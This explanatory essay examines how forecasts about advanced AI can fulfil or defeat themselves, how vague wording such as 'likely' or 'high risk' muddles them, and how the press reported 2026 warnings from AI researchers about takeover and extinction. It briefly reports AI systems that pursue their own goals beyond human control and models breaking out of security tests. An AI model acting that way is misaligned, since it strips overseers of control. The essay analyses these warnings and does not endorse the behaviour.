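# How ambiguous and self-fulfilling forecasts affect AI risk and policy

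## What it means for a forecast to change its own outcome

Investors, officials, engineers and company directors read forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and can act on them. Their actions can make the predicted event more or less likely, or make the forecast hard to judge afterwards. Social scientists and philosophers have studied this problem since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in banks, schools and hospitals, and most of the useful concepts come from that work.

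The best-known example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes an invented bank in 1932 that is sound and would survive for years if a rumour did not spread that it cannot pay what it owes. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true from the start. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

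A warning can look mistaken because it worked. In an example from *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (2026), by Xie, Zhang and Cheung, a hospital's prediction model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, staff step in early, and the patient stabilises. Anyone who later checks the alert against the patient's record will find no emergency and may well count the alert as a mistake. The same can happen with warnings to whole societies. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter Unfolding Atlas, mentions flood forecasts that lead people to build dikes and climate forecasts that lead governments to cut emissions.

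A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes the predicted outcome more likely because people respond to it, and a *self-defeating forecast* makes it less likely for the same reason. These definitions are looser than Merton's, which required a belief that starts out false and becomes true. Many forecasts are probabilities, and a 30% chance of a recession does not become true or false in that way. But people's reactions can push the real chance up to 50% or down to 10%. Whether any published probability would still be correct after everyone reacted to it (a fixed point) is a separate mathematical question. A disaster can still follow a self-defeating forecast, because prevention makes it less likely without necessarily ruling it out.

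### How much a belief can do

Rumours have brought down sound banks less often than one might think from the parable. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, use a simple model to show where belief matters. In an illustrative case, a bank owes its depositors $90 million and holds $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans. After paying out its cash it still owes $70 million, so it is solvent if the loans eventually bring in at least 87.5 cents on the dollar. But if a run forced the bank to close, and closure destroyed a tenth of the loans' value, the loans would have to be worth at least 97.2 cents on the dollar beforehand for depositors who stayed put to get all their money back.

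The bank's survival depends on what depositors expect of one another only when the value is between 87.5 and 97.2 cents. Below that range the bank fails whatever anybody believes, and above it nobody has a reason to run.

Correia and colleagues estimated how many real failures fell into that gap among US national banks that failed before federal deposit insurance, using the sums that receivers later recovered. The share of failures that involved a run on a solvent bank was 8% if closure destroyed no value and 22% if it destroyed 20% of a bank's value. The researchers regard both assumptions as extreme. Government examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, although their records cover the Great Depression poorly and runs may have mattered more then. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, treats the Chicago panic of June 1932 as the setting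 of the parable. Even in that panic, the banks that failed were weaker beforehand than the banks that survived.

Sound banks did face runs, but they usually survived because other banks lent them money, investors put in new capital, or managers suspended withdrawals until the panic had passed. So a rumour could bring down a bank that was already in trouble, but seldom a strong one. Judging whether an AI forecast fulfilled itself similarly requires knowing how close companies and governments already were to doing what it predicted.

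### Forecasts, warnings, scenarios and uncertainty

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely something is to happen, or when. A *warning* is a forecast of harm issued so that others will act on it. A *scenario* is a detailed, coherent account of one possible future, which need not come with a probability. A text can be more than one of these. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario because it tells a dated story about the arrival of superhuman AI, but it also states that the story is their best guess and that they aim for predictive accuracy.

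In ordinary speech and in the phrase "AI risk", *risk* means the possibility of harm. Decision theorists often use it more narrowly, for a situation in which people know the possible outcomes and can agree on their probabilities, as insurers roughly can about house fires. Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the full range of outcomes.

Advanced AI is a case of deep uncertainty. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. This makes the effects of forecasts harder to detect. An insurer can compare the rate of fires after a safety campaign with the known rate before it. But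 there is no agreed starting probability for an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to tell how far a warning has changed it.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Misalignment* is when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. *Frontier companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models.

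### Cause, accuracy and intention

A widely read forecast can come true without causing the outcome, because the forecaster may simply have been right. For example, a bank examiner who reads a failing bank's accounts and predicts its collapse has not caused the collapse.

Biggs explains the difference between a belief that causes an outcome and one that merely predicts it with the example of a teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted, gives the pupil harder work, and sees excellent results. The belief caused the results if the pupil would have done worse under a teacher with a low opinion of them, and merely reflected the pupil's talent if the pupil would have done just as well. People in the classroom cannot easily tell which happened. Accurate beliefs are common, as research on American schools finds that teachers' expectations mostly match pupils' earlier test scores.

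Some people publish a prediction to bring about the outcome it describes. The philosophers King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that this works only if somebody takes the prediction at face value. Once everyone involved knows its purpose, it stops being a prediction and becomes more like a plan. Moore's Law partly followed this pattern. It began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and the semiconductor industry then adopted it as a baseline for joint planning. Gordon Moore, whom Sarma and colleagues quote, called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if its chips improved more slowly than the law predicted.

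In a footnote that appears in a LessWrong discussion, *se gyges response to ai 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues reject mixing prediction with recommendation for a self-fulfilling effect, and add that they hope their story does not come true. The same group published its recommendations in a separate proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes that plan, which calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040. If superintelligence arrived in 2032, it would prove a forecast of 2040 wrong. It would not prove the plan wrong in the same way, though the plan could still be unwise or governments could ignore it. The group's stated intentions don't establish what effect either text has had, because people who sincerely want to slow AI down can publish something that speeds it up.

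### Evidence that a forecast changed its outcome

Showing that a forecast changed its own outcome requires evidence that someone responded to it, an explanation of how that response affected the outcome, and a comparison with what would have happened without the forecast.

A response is an action somebody takes because of the forecast. Attention alone does not count. Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. If a budget, an order or a negotiating position changed as a result, that would be a response. Even a poor forecast can get a response. King and Mertens note that people rely on predictions because the predictor is famous, because others are relying on them, or because no other prediction is available.

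A forecast can change its own outcome by changing the event itself or by changing how people measure it. King and Mertens illustrate this with software that predicts where crime will be high. The police send more patrols there, the patrols record more offences, and the prediction comes true even though the residents are behaving as before. If the patrols deter crime instead, and someone counts crime independently of police reports, the patrols make the same prediction false. Similarly, a forecast of AGI by a certain year might come true because it attracted money for the research. It might also appear to come true because a company under pressure to meet the date announced that its current model qualifies.

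It is hard to compare outcomes with and without a forecast. The cleanest way is to assign forecasts at random, as Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson did in an American elementary school in the 1960s. They randomly picked about a fifth of the children and told the teachers that a test had shown these children were about to bloom. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained more on an IQ test than the rest. Talent could not explain the gap because the children were chosen at random. Biggs reports that later experiments of this kind, when pooled, found a gain of about a third of a standard deviation under the most favourable conditions. This effect is real but modest, with about 63% of the favoured pupils scoring above the median of the others.

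When researchers can't run a randomised experiment, they can look for cases where a belief was demonstrably false, or check whether earlier conditions already explain the outcome. The bank studies do the second. *Failing Banks* (2026), by Correia, Luck and Verner, shows that simple figures from published accounts predict failures well, which leaves less to attribute to panic.

Sometimes the outcome cannot be compared with what would have happened without the forecast. King and Mertens describe doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies. It is obvious how the doctors acted on the prediction and how that could lead to death, but no one can observe the same patient kept on support, and nobody has a reason to check a prediction that came true. People do check a warning that prevented the outcome it predicted, and they find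 an apparent error. Xie and colleagues want forecasters to record the forecast, the rule for acting on it and the action taken, then estimate what would have happened otherwise before judging the forecast. They concede that this estimate cannot come from the record alone and must rest on explicit assumptions or outside evidence such as experiments.

Whether a forecast changed the outcome also depends on whether "the outcome" means the event itself or its timing. King and Mertens liken some self-fulfilling predictions to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one. The bonfire caused the fire, yet the forest would have burned anyway. Similarly, if someone would have built AGI sooner or later, forecasts may have brought it forward by three years without being the reason it was built at all. That difference in timing matters to anyone who needs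 those years to prepare.

### Why AI forecasts are especially exposed

Many of the people who forecast AI can also build it, fund it or forbid it, whereas a meteorologist cannot make it rain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Each of them runs a company whose spending and hiring affect whether that prediction comes true. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause a run only if many depositors act on it, but a handful of executives and officials can change the pace of frontier AI by themselves.

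Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation look urgent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or breed complacency. The direction is less certain than this suggests, because regulators who feel urgency may well slow a technology down, and the same forecast can have both effects on different readers. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If so, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

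Forecasters who know that their warnings can prompt precautions face an awkward choice, which *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes for climate scientists. They can publish the risk as it would be if nobody acted, and later look alarmist. Or they can publish a lower number that allows for the precautions they expect, but then people may not worry enough to take them. Forecasters can avoid this choice by making *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of what will happen if a particular event or policy occurs, and giving a number for each case. They usually publish probabilities of AI catastrophe without stating which case they assume. If one person puts the chance at 10% and another at 50%, they may agree about the technology and disagree only about how much governments will do about it.

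## How wording and definitions make AI forecasts ambiguous

People need to know what a forecast predicts to respond to it sensibly or check it afterwards. A complete forecast gives an event, a date, a probability and the conditions under which that probability holds. Forecasts about advanced AI often leave out at least one. Readers supply the missing details, usually without noticing, so two people can read the same forecast and prepare for different things.

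### The event

The meaning of "AGI by 2030" depends on how AGI is defined, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and closely related terms. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". A stricter definition requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning and memory. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

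Forecasters who share a definition of AGI may still be predicting different moments: when a company first has such a system, when it is widely used, or when it measurably affects wages, output or military power. These moments can be far apart. US manufacturing took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Definitions can also affect policy. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

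Forecasting websites have to choose events that someone can verify, which tends to make the target narrower and easier to reach. On Metaculus, the median predicted date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Expert surveys give later dates, probably in part because Metaculus uses a definition that is easier to meet.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from an autumn 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey went to researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. The study appeared in a journal in October 2025, and early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the latest large expert survey. But the answers date from the year GPT-4 was released, so they are a poor guide to what researchers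 expect now.

For questions about timing, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Newspapers quote the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. That year is the median of the combined forecast, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

The researchers asked some people about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation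 at about the same time. The researchers also told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

A 2016 survey of 352 researchers found a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their combined forecast put full automation of labour 122 years away, again more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed, but they suggest several possible reasons. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have pictured adoption despite the instructions. People who got the occupations question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Also, only the tasks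 question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so somebody who expected a war or a ban on AI research would have counted it only when answering the occupations question.

The answers also depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first format put the 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers weighted them equally. The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

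Definitions also differ between studies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the same abbreviation, HLMI, for machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a much lower bar than doing every task. Even Sarma and colleagues, whose review warns about definitions, at one point describe the 2047 forecast as if it concerned "most human professions" and a "typical human". They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the survey told people to ignore. A minister reading a one-page summary is likely to make the same mistakes.

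Answers to questions about danger also depend on wording. Respondents gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen *because people could not control advanced AI*. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

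In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a newer panel of experts. According to Sarma and colleagues, the panel's median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That describes an effect on society, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2047 forecast.

### Medians and most likely years

"By 2030" can mean before 2030 starts or before it ends, and that one-year difference matters when timelines are short. Confusing the median year with the single most likely year is a bigger problem. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The most likely year is the one in which the forecaster thinks the event has the highest chance of happening, though that chance may be small.

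Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2030. If the forecaster tells a journalist that 2028 is the most likely date, readers will probably think the forecaster expects AGI by then, even though the forecast gives a 70% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2028.

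Forecasts of AI often have this shape, because the event could come soon but could also take a very long time. The combined forecast in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance to the period up to 2027 and 40% to the following twenty years. An average year before 2027 therefore carried slightly more probability than an average year between 2027 and 2047, and the most likely single year may well have been long before the median. Likewise, the year in the title of a scenario such as *AI 2027* is not a median unless it is presented as one.

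### What people mean by "likely"

Many warnings about AI contain no numbers. Intelligence agencies faced this problem decades ago. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA's Sherman Kent (1964) describes an officer presenting aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer can give its exact position and runway length, but can say only that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield and that it is "possible" the other side will extend it. Kent wanted analysts to use a few such expressions consistently. In 1951, US analysts had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Readers could tell from this that the danger deserved attention, but not whether the chance was nearer 20% or 80%. According to a later CIA note on the essay, Kent's efforts to put numbers on these judgements did not prevail.

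Official scales that assign probabilities to words don't match. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66–100% for the UN's climate panel, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. An outcome with a 95% chance is therefore "likely" only on the climate panel's scale.

Readers do not follow these scales closely. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which the European Food Safety Authority uses, summarises experiments by Budescu and colleagues on the climate panel's terms. The numbers people attached to the terms agreed poorly with the official ones, and showing them the official table helped only slightly. Some people put the terms in the wrong order. People also interpreted terms for high probabilities as too low and terms for low probabilities as too high. They may therefore be less alarmed than a writer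 intends when told that a disaster is very likely, and may not be reassured when told that it is very unlikely.

Research on health finds the same spread. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies that asked people to turn probability words into numbers. "Very likely" averaged 84%, below the climate panel's minimum of 90% for the same phrase, and "rare" averaged 10%. Individual answers varied widely around these averages. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, and the same reader's interpretation may change with context, such as how common the event usually is.

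US intelligence guidelines now assign numbers to phrases about probability, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". But *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that people often ignore guidelines like these.

### Christiano's "high risk"

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published in Forbes Australia, reported the most widely quoted claim from the lectures, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

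"High risk" is even vaguer than "likely", because it can refer to how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. A surgeon might call an operation high-risk if one patient in twenty dies, though the patient will very likely survive.

According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots", with anyone trying to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to put a number on "high", but thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would slow development and lower the risk, but thought it would remain exceptionally high even then.

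Days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within one year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year on the current path.

Christiano's figures of 10%, one in three and 50% refer to different events, periods and conditions, which a reader who saw them in separate reports might mistake for indecision. The figures are reasonably consistent. A constant yearly risk of about 21% adds up to 50% over three years, since the chance of avoiding the outcome throughout is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about a half. That is in line with "significantly above 10%" for the first year at full speed. The first-year figure should be somewhat below 21%, because Christiano also told the audience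 that much of the risk lies further out.

Wells quoted the definition and the condition in full but left both out of the article's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano's 50% estimate was for an AI takeover, and he thought it only "reasonably likely" that many people would die if one happened. If that phrase means 60%, the chance of many deaths within three years is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, even with the fastest possible development.

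*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) applied the coin flip to "the next year or so". In Newsweek, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) linked the lecture to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic with a similar warning. The Newsweek headline was close to something Christiano told the audience, but is easy to misread. The most likely cause of someone's death can have a probability well below 50%, because heart disease, cancer and all other causes share the remainder.

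### One sentence as four forecasts

"AI could kill everyone by 2030" has most of these problems. "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero. The sentence doesn't specify whether AI would act by itself or somebody would use it as a weapon, or what companies and governments would be doing in the meantime. It might also mean only that AI will be able to kill everyone by then. The table gives four more precise versions. Their probabilities are invented, but one person could consistently hold all four.

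| Forecast | Probability | What it would mainly support |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of every human being before 2031, allowing for whatever companies and governments do to prevent it. | 2% | Funding for prevention, as for other unlikely disasters |
| If companies develop AI as fast as they can, AI systems take control before 2031 and people cannot reverse it. | 40% | An enforced slowdown, if one would lower the figure |
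| Before 2031, at least one company has an AI system that would be capable of killing everyone. | 50% | Testing, protection against theft and strict limits on what the system can access |
| Before 2031, a person or group uses AI to create a disease that kills everyone. | 0.1% | Checks on orders for genetic material and limits on the help AI gives with biology |

The highest of these numbers is 500 times the lowest, so a journalist could fairly quote this person as either very worried or barely worried.

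The forecast of 2% is closest to the original sentence but least useful to a government, because it mixes the danger with a guess about how well governments will respond. The conditional forecast of 40% is more useful, but a government also needs the same person's forecast under an enforced slowdown to compare it with. If that forecast is 5%, the slowdown looks very valuable. If it is still 40%, the slowdown achieves nothing by 2031, although it might help later.

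The precise versions can also count for or against the forecaster. If everyone is alive in 2031, the original sentence will not have been wrong, because "could" allowed for that, but the outcome would count against a forecaster who had said 90%.

### Whether numbers convey false certainty

One objection to these forecasts is that nobody can know the probability of an unprecedented event, so a figure such as 10% is a guess presented as a measurement. The survey results partly support this objection. If a change of format can move an answer from 17 years to 34, nobody should plan around 2047 as though it were an exact date. Sarma and colleagues decline to give a date for AGI because they think such precision would be misleading.

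But a forecaster who warns of a "high risk" without giving a number still has some rough probability in mind, and readers will supply their own, which may be very different. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* raises the possibility that people prefer vague words partly for strategic reasons. Someone who warned of a "high risk" can claim foresight after a disaster and reasonable caution if there isn't one.

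A forecaster can give a number without pretending to be exact. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" tells people roughly how large he thinks the danger is, without implying that he can distinguish 10% from 12%. A range given with reasons does the same. A figure with a decimal point usually implies too much precision, and so does a survey average reported without the spread of answers.

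The objection applies more strongly to what happens to numbers after publication. Wilkins opened with the coin flip but shortened its period from three years to about one, and gave its condition only further down the article. A bare "50%" may mislead people more than "high risk" does, because it looks complete and they have no reason to ask what was left out. So it helps to put the event, date and condition in the same sentence as the number, where they are harder to cut. The experiments on probability words measured which numbers people attach to words, so they do not settle how much certainty readers infer from a number.

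### Disagreement that remains

Forecasters would still disagree even if their questions were better worded. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance of this at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

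Larger groups are divided too, even on events with a fairly clear definition. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%, a tenfold difference in odds. In an earlier tournament, specialists and people with excellent records at forecasting ordinary world events still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion.

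Much of the remaining dispute is about how the technology will behave. For example, forecasts of how fast AI will pass human level depend heavily on how quickly it can take over the work of AI researchers, and clearer definitions cannot settle that. People also don't always know how much they disagree. The answers in the 2023 survey varied widely, yet only 10% of the researchers who were asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task.

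People who disagree about AI timelines have seldom answered the same question, so it is hard to say how much of the public argument over AI is only about wording. When they do answer the same question, their disagreement may matter less than they expected. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one was high enough to require a serious plan.

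## How the public, press and officials interpret contested warnings

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can test whether its next model might escape human control, so people judge even a precisely worded warning by its source. They consider what the source is in a position to know, what it stands to gain, and whether it acts as though it believes the warning. These questions are sensible, but the answers are only indirect evidence about the danger, because neither a profit motive nor a financial sacrifice shows whether a warning is correct.

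### Signals, noise and false alarms

Studies of military surprise help explain why officials miss warnings that look obvious afterwards. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had plenty of relevant evidence before Japan attacked in December 1941, including decoded Japanese messages. But they had far more "noise", evidence that was irrelevant or pointed to other targets, and could tell the two apart only in hindsight. Commanders in Hawaii received a general warning of war ten days before the attack. The army commander took it as a reason to guard against sabotage, so he grouped his aircraft close together, which made them easier to bomb.

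The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes are usually made by the leaders who receive intelligence, not the people who collect it. Leaders' expectations shape how they interpret ambiguous evidence. A more sensitive warning system does not solve this, because it also produces more false alarms, which make people respond less to later warnings. In May 1973, for example, Israel called up reserves because Egypt seemed about to attack, and no war came. When Egyptian forces massed again in October, Israel did not fully mobilise until the day of the attack. Yet the May alarm may not have been false, since the mobilisation could have helped to deter Egypt.

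The evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the "cry wolf" effect, is mixed. Some of the strongest evidence comes from American tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different rates of false alarms and estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher. But casualty figures don't show what people thought or did when the warning came. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that their impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the true local rate. The true rate also didn't predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

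Experience with hurricanes also suggests that one false alarm does little harm. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied South Carolina residents who were ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore elsewhere. The first order had little effect on how most of them responded to the second. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost led them to follow it more often.

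These findings are hard to apply to AI because people hear many tornado warnings and learn within an hour or so whether each one was right. Nobody can yet call a warning about 2030 a false alarm. Some readers still feel they have heard it before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, for example, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

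### Coxon's and Hubinger's posts

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes much of the rest of the thread, in which Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but trusted nobody else to build it responsibly. He was hopeful that companies and governments could agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

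Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. In a follow-up quoted by TheWrap, he said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

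Headlines omitted much of this detail. Coxon had reported what other people believe, but Fortune's headline on a commentary by Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented the belief as his own claim. He may well share it, but talking to colleagues every day qualifies a researcher to report their opinions, not to speak as an authority on extinction. Coxon's own forecast on Fox News, according to a post that The Daily Wire reproduces, was conditional and concerned what AI might be *able* to do. He said that, unless development slows down, AI that improves itself might be able to seize control of the world before the end of 2030.

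Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also merged the researchers' dates. It opened by saying that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Anthropic had no plan for what to do if AI killed everyone, when Hubinger had said that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. It also credited Coxon with remarks made by a third researcher, Samuel Marks. The headline of NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* was alarming, but the article included Hubinger's reassurance about current models and noted that his number was not Anthropic's official estimate.

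Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four warnings like Coxon's from inside the industry since 2023, some by more senior people. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's posts passed 100 million within days, so people had clearly not tired of such warnings. By then the public had read about AI models breaking out of security tests, most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, and a current manager had confirmed what Coxon said.

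Lichtenberg suggests another reason, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the number of views is no evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

### Honest warning, marketing, distraction or threat

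Many readers took the posts as sincere. Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar odds before. But the phrase "the people building AI" is broader than the evidence supports. In a post quoted by NDTV, Arun Rao, who builds machine-learning systems and teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that such views are common at Anthropic, less so at OpenAI, and not that common at other companies. People who already worry about extinction may also be more likely to join Anthropic.

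The posts are much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof and no examples that a regulator could act on, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon had revealed nothing secret about either company's practices. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of rivals, but he feared the pressure to race would make it do so later.

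Other readers suspected marketing. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from a planned sale of shares that could value it at about $2 trillion. Hall also pleaded with investors not to buy the shares.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that, whatever the companies' leaders believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid discussing the harm that AI already does, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The concern is reasonable, since politicians have limited time. But if Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres made people more receptive to Coxon, worries about present harm and about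 extinction may strengthen each other rather than compete.

Newport read the posts as close to a threat, with employees of an American company announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. That reading is unfair to Coxon, who had just resigned and called for a slowdown, and Marks had said that he was writing in a personal capacity. Newport's moral objection is stronger than his headline. Someone who knowingly imposes such a risk on others has to justify it, however sincerely they regret it, and Axios observed that almost nobody outside the industry would accept a 10% chance of disaster from an aircraft or a drug. Axios also noted that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders tend to hear the figure as they would a safety engineer's report of a fault.

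### How senators, the Pentagon and the White House responded

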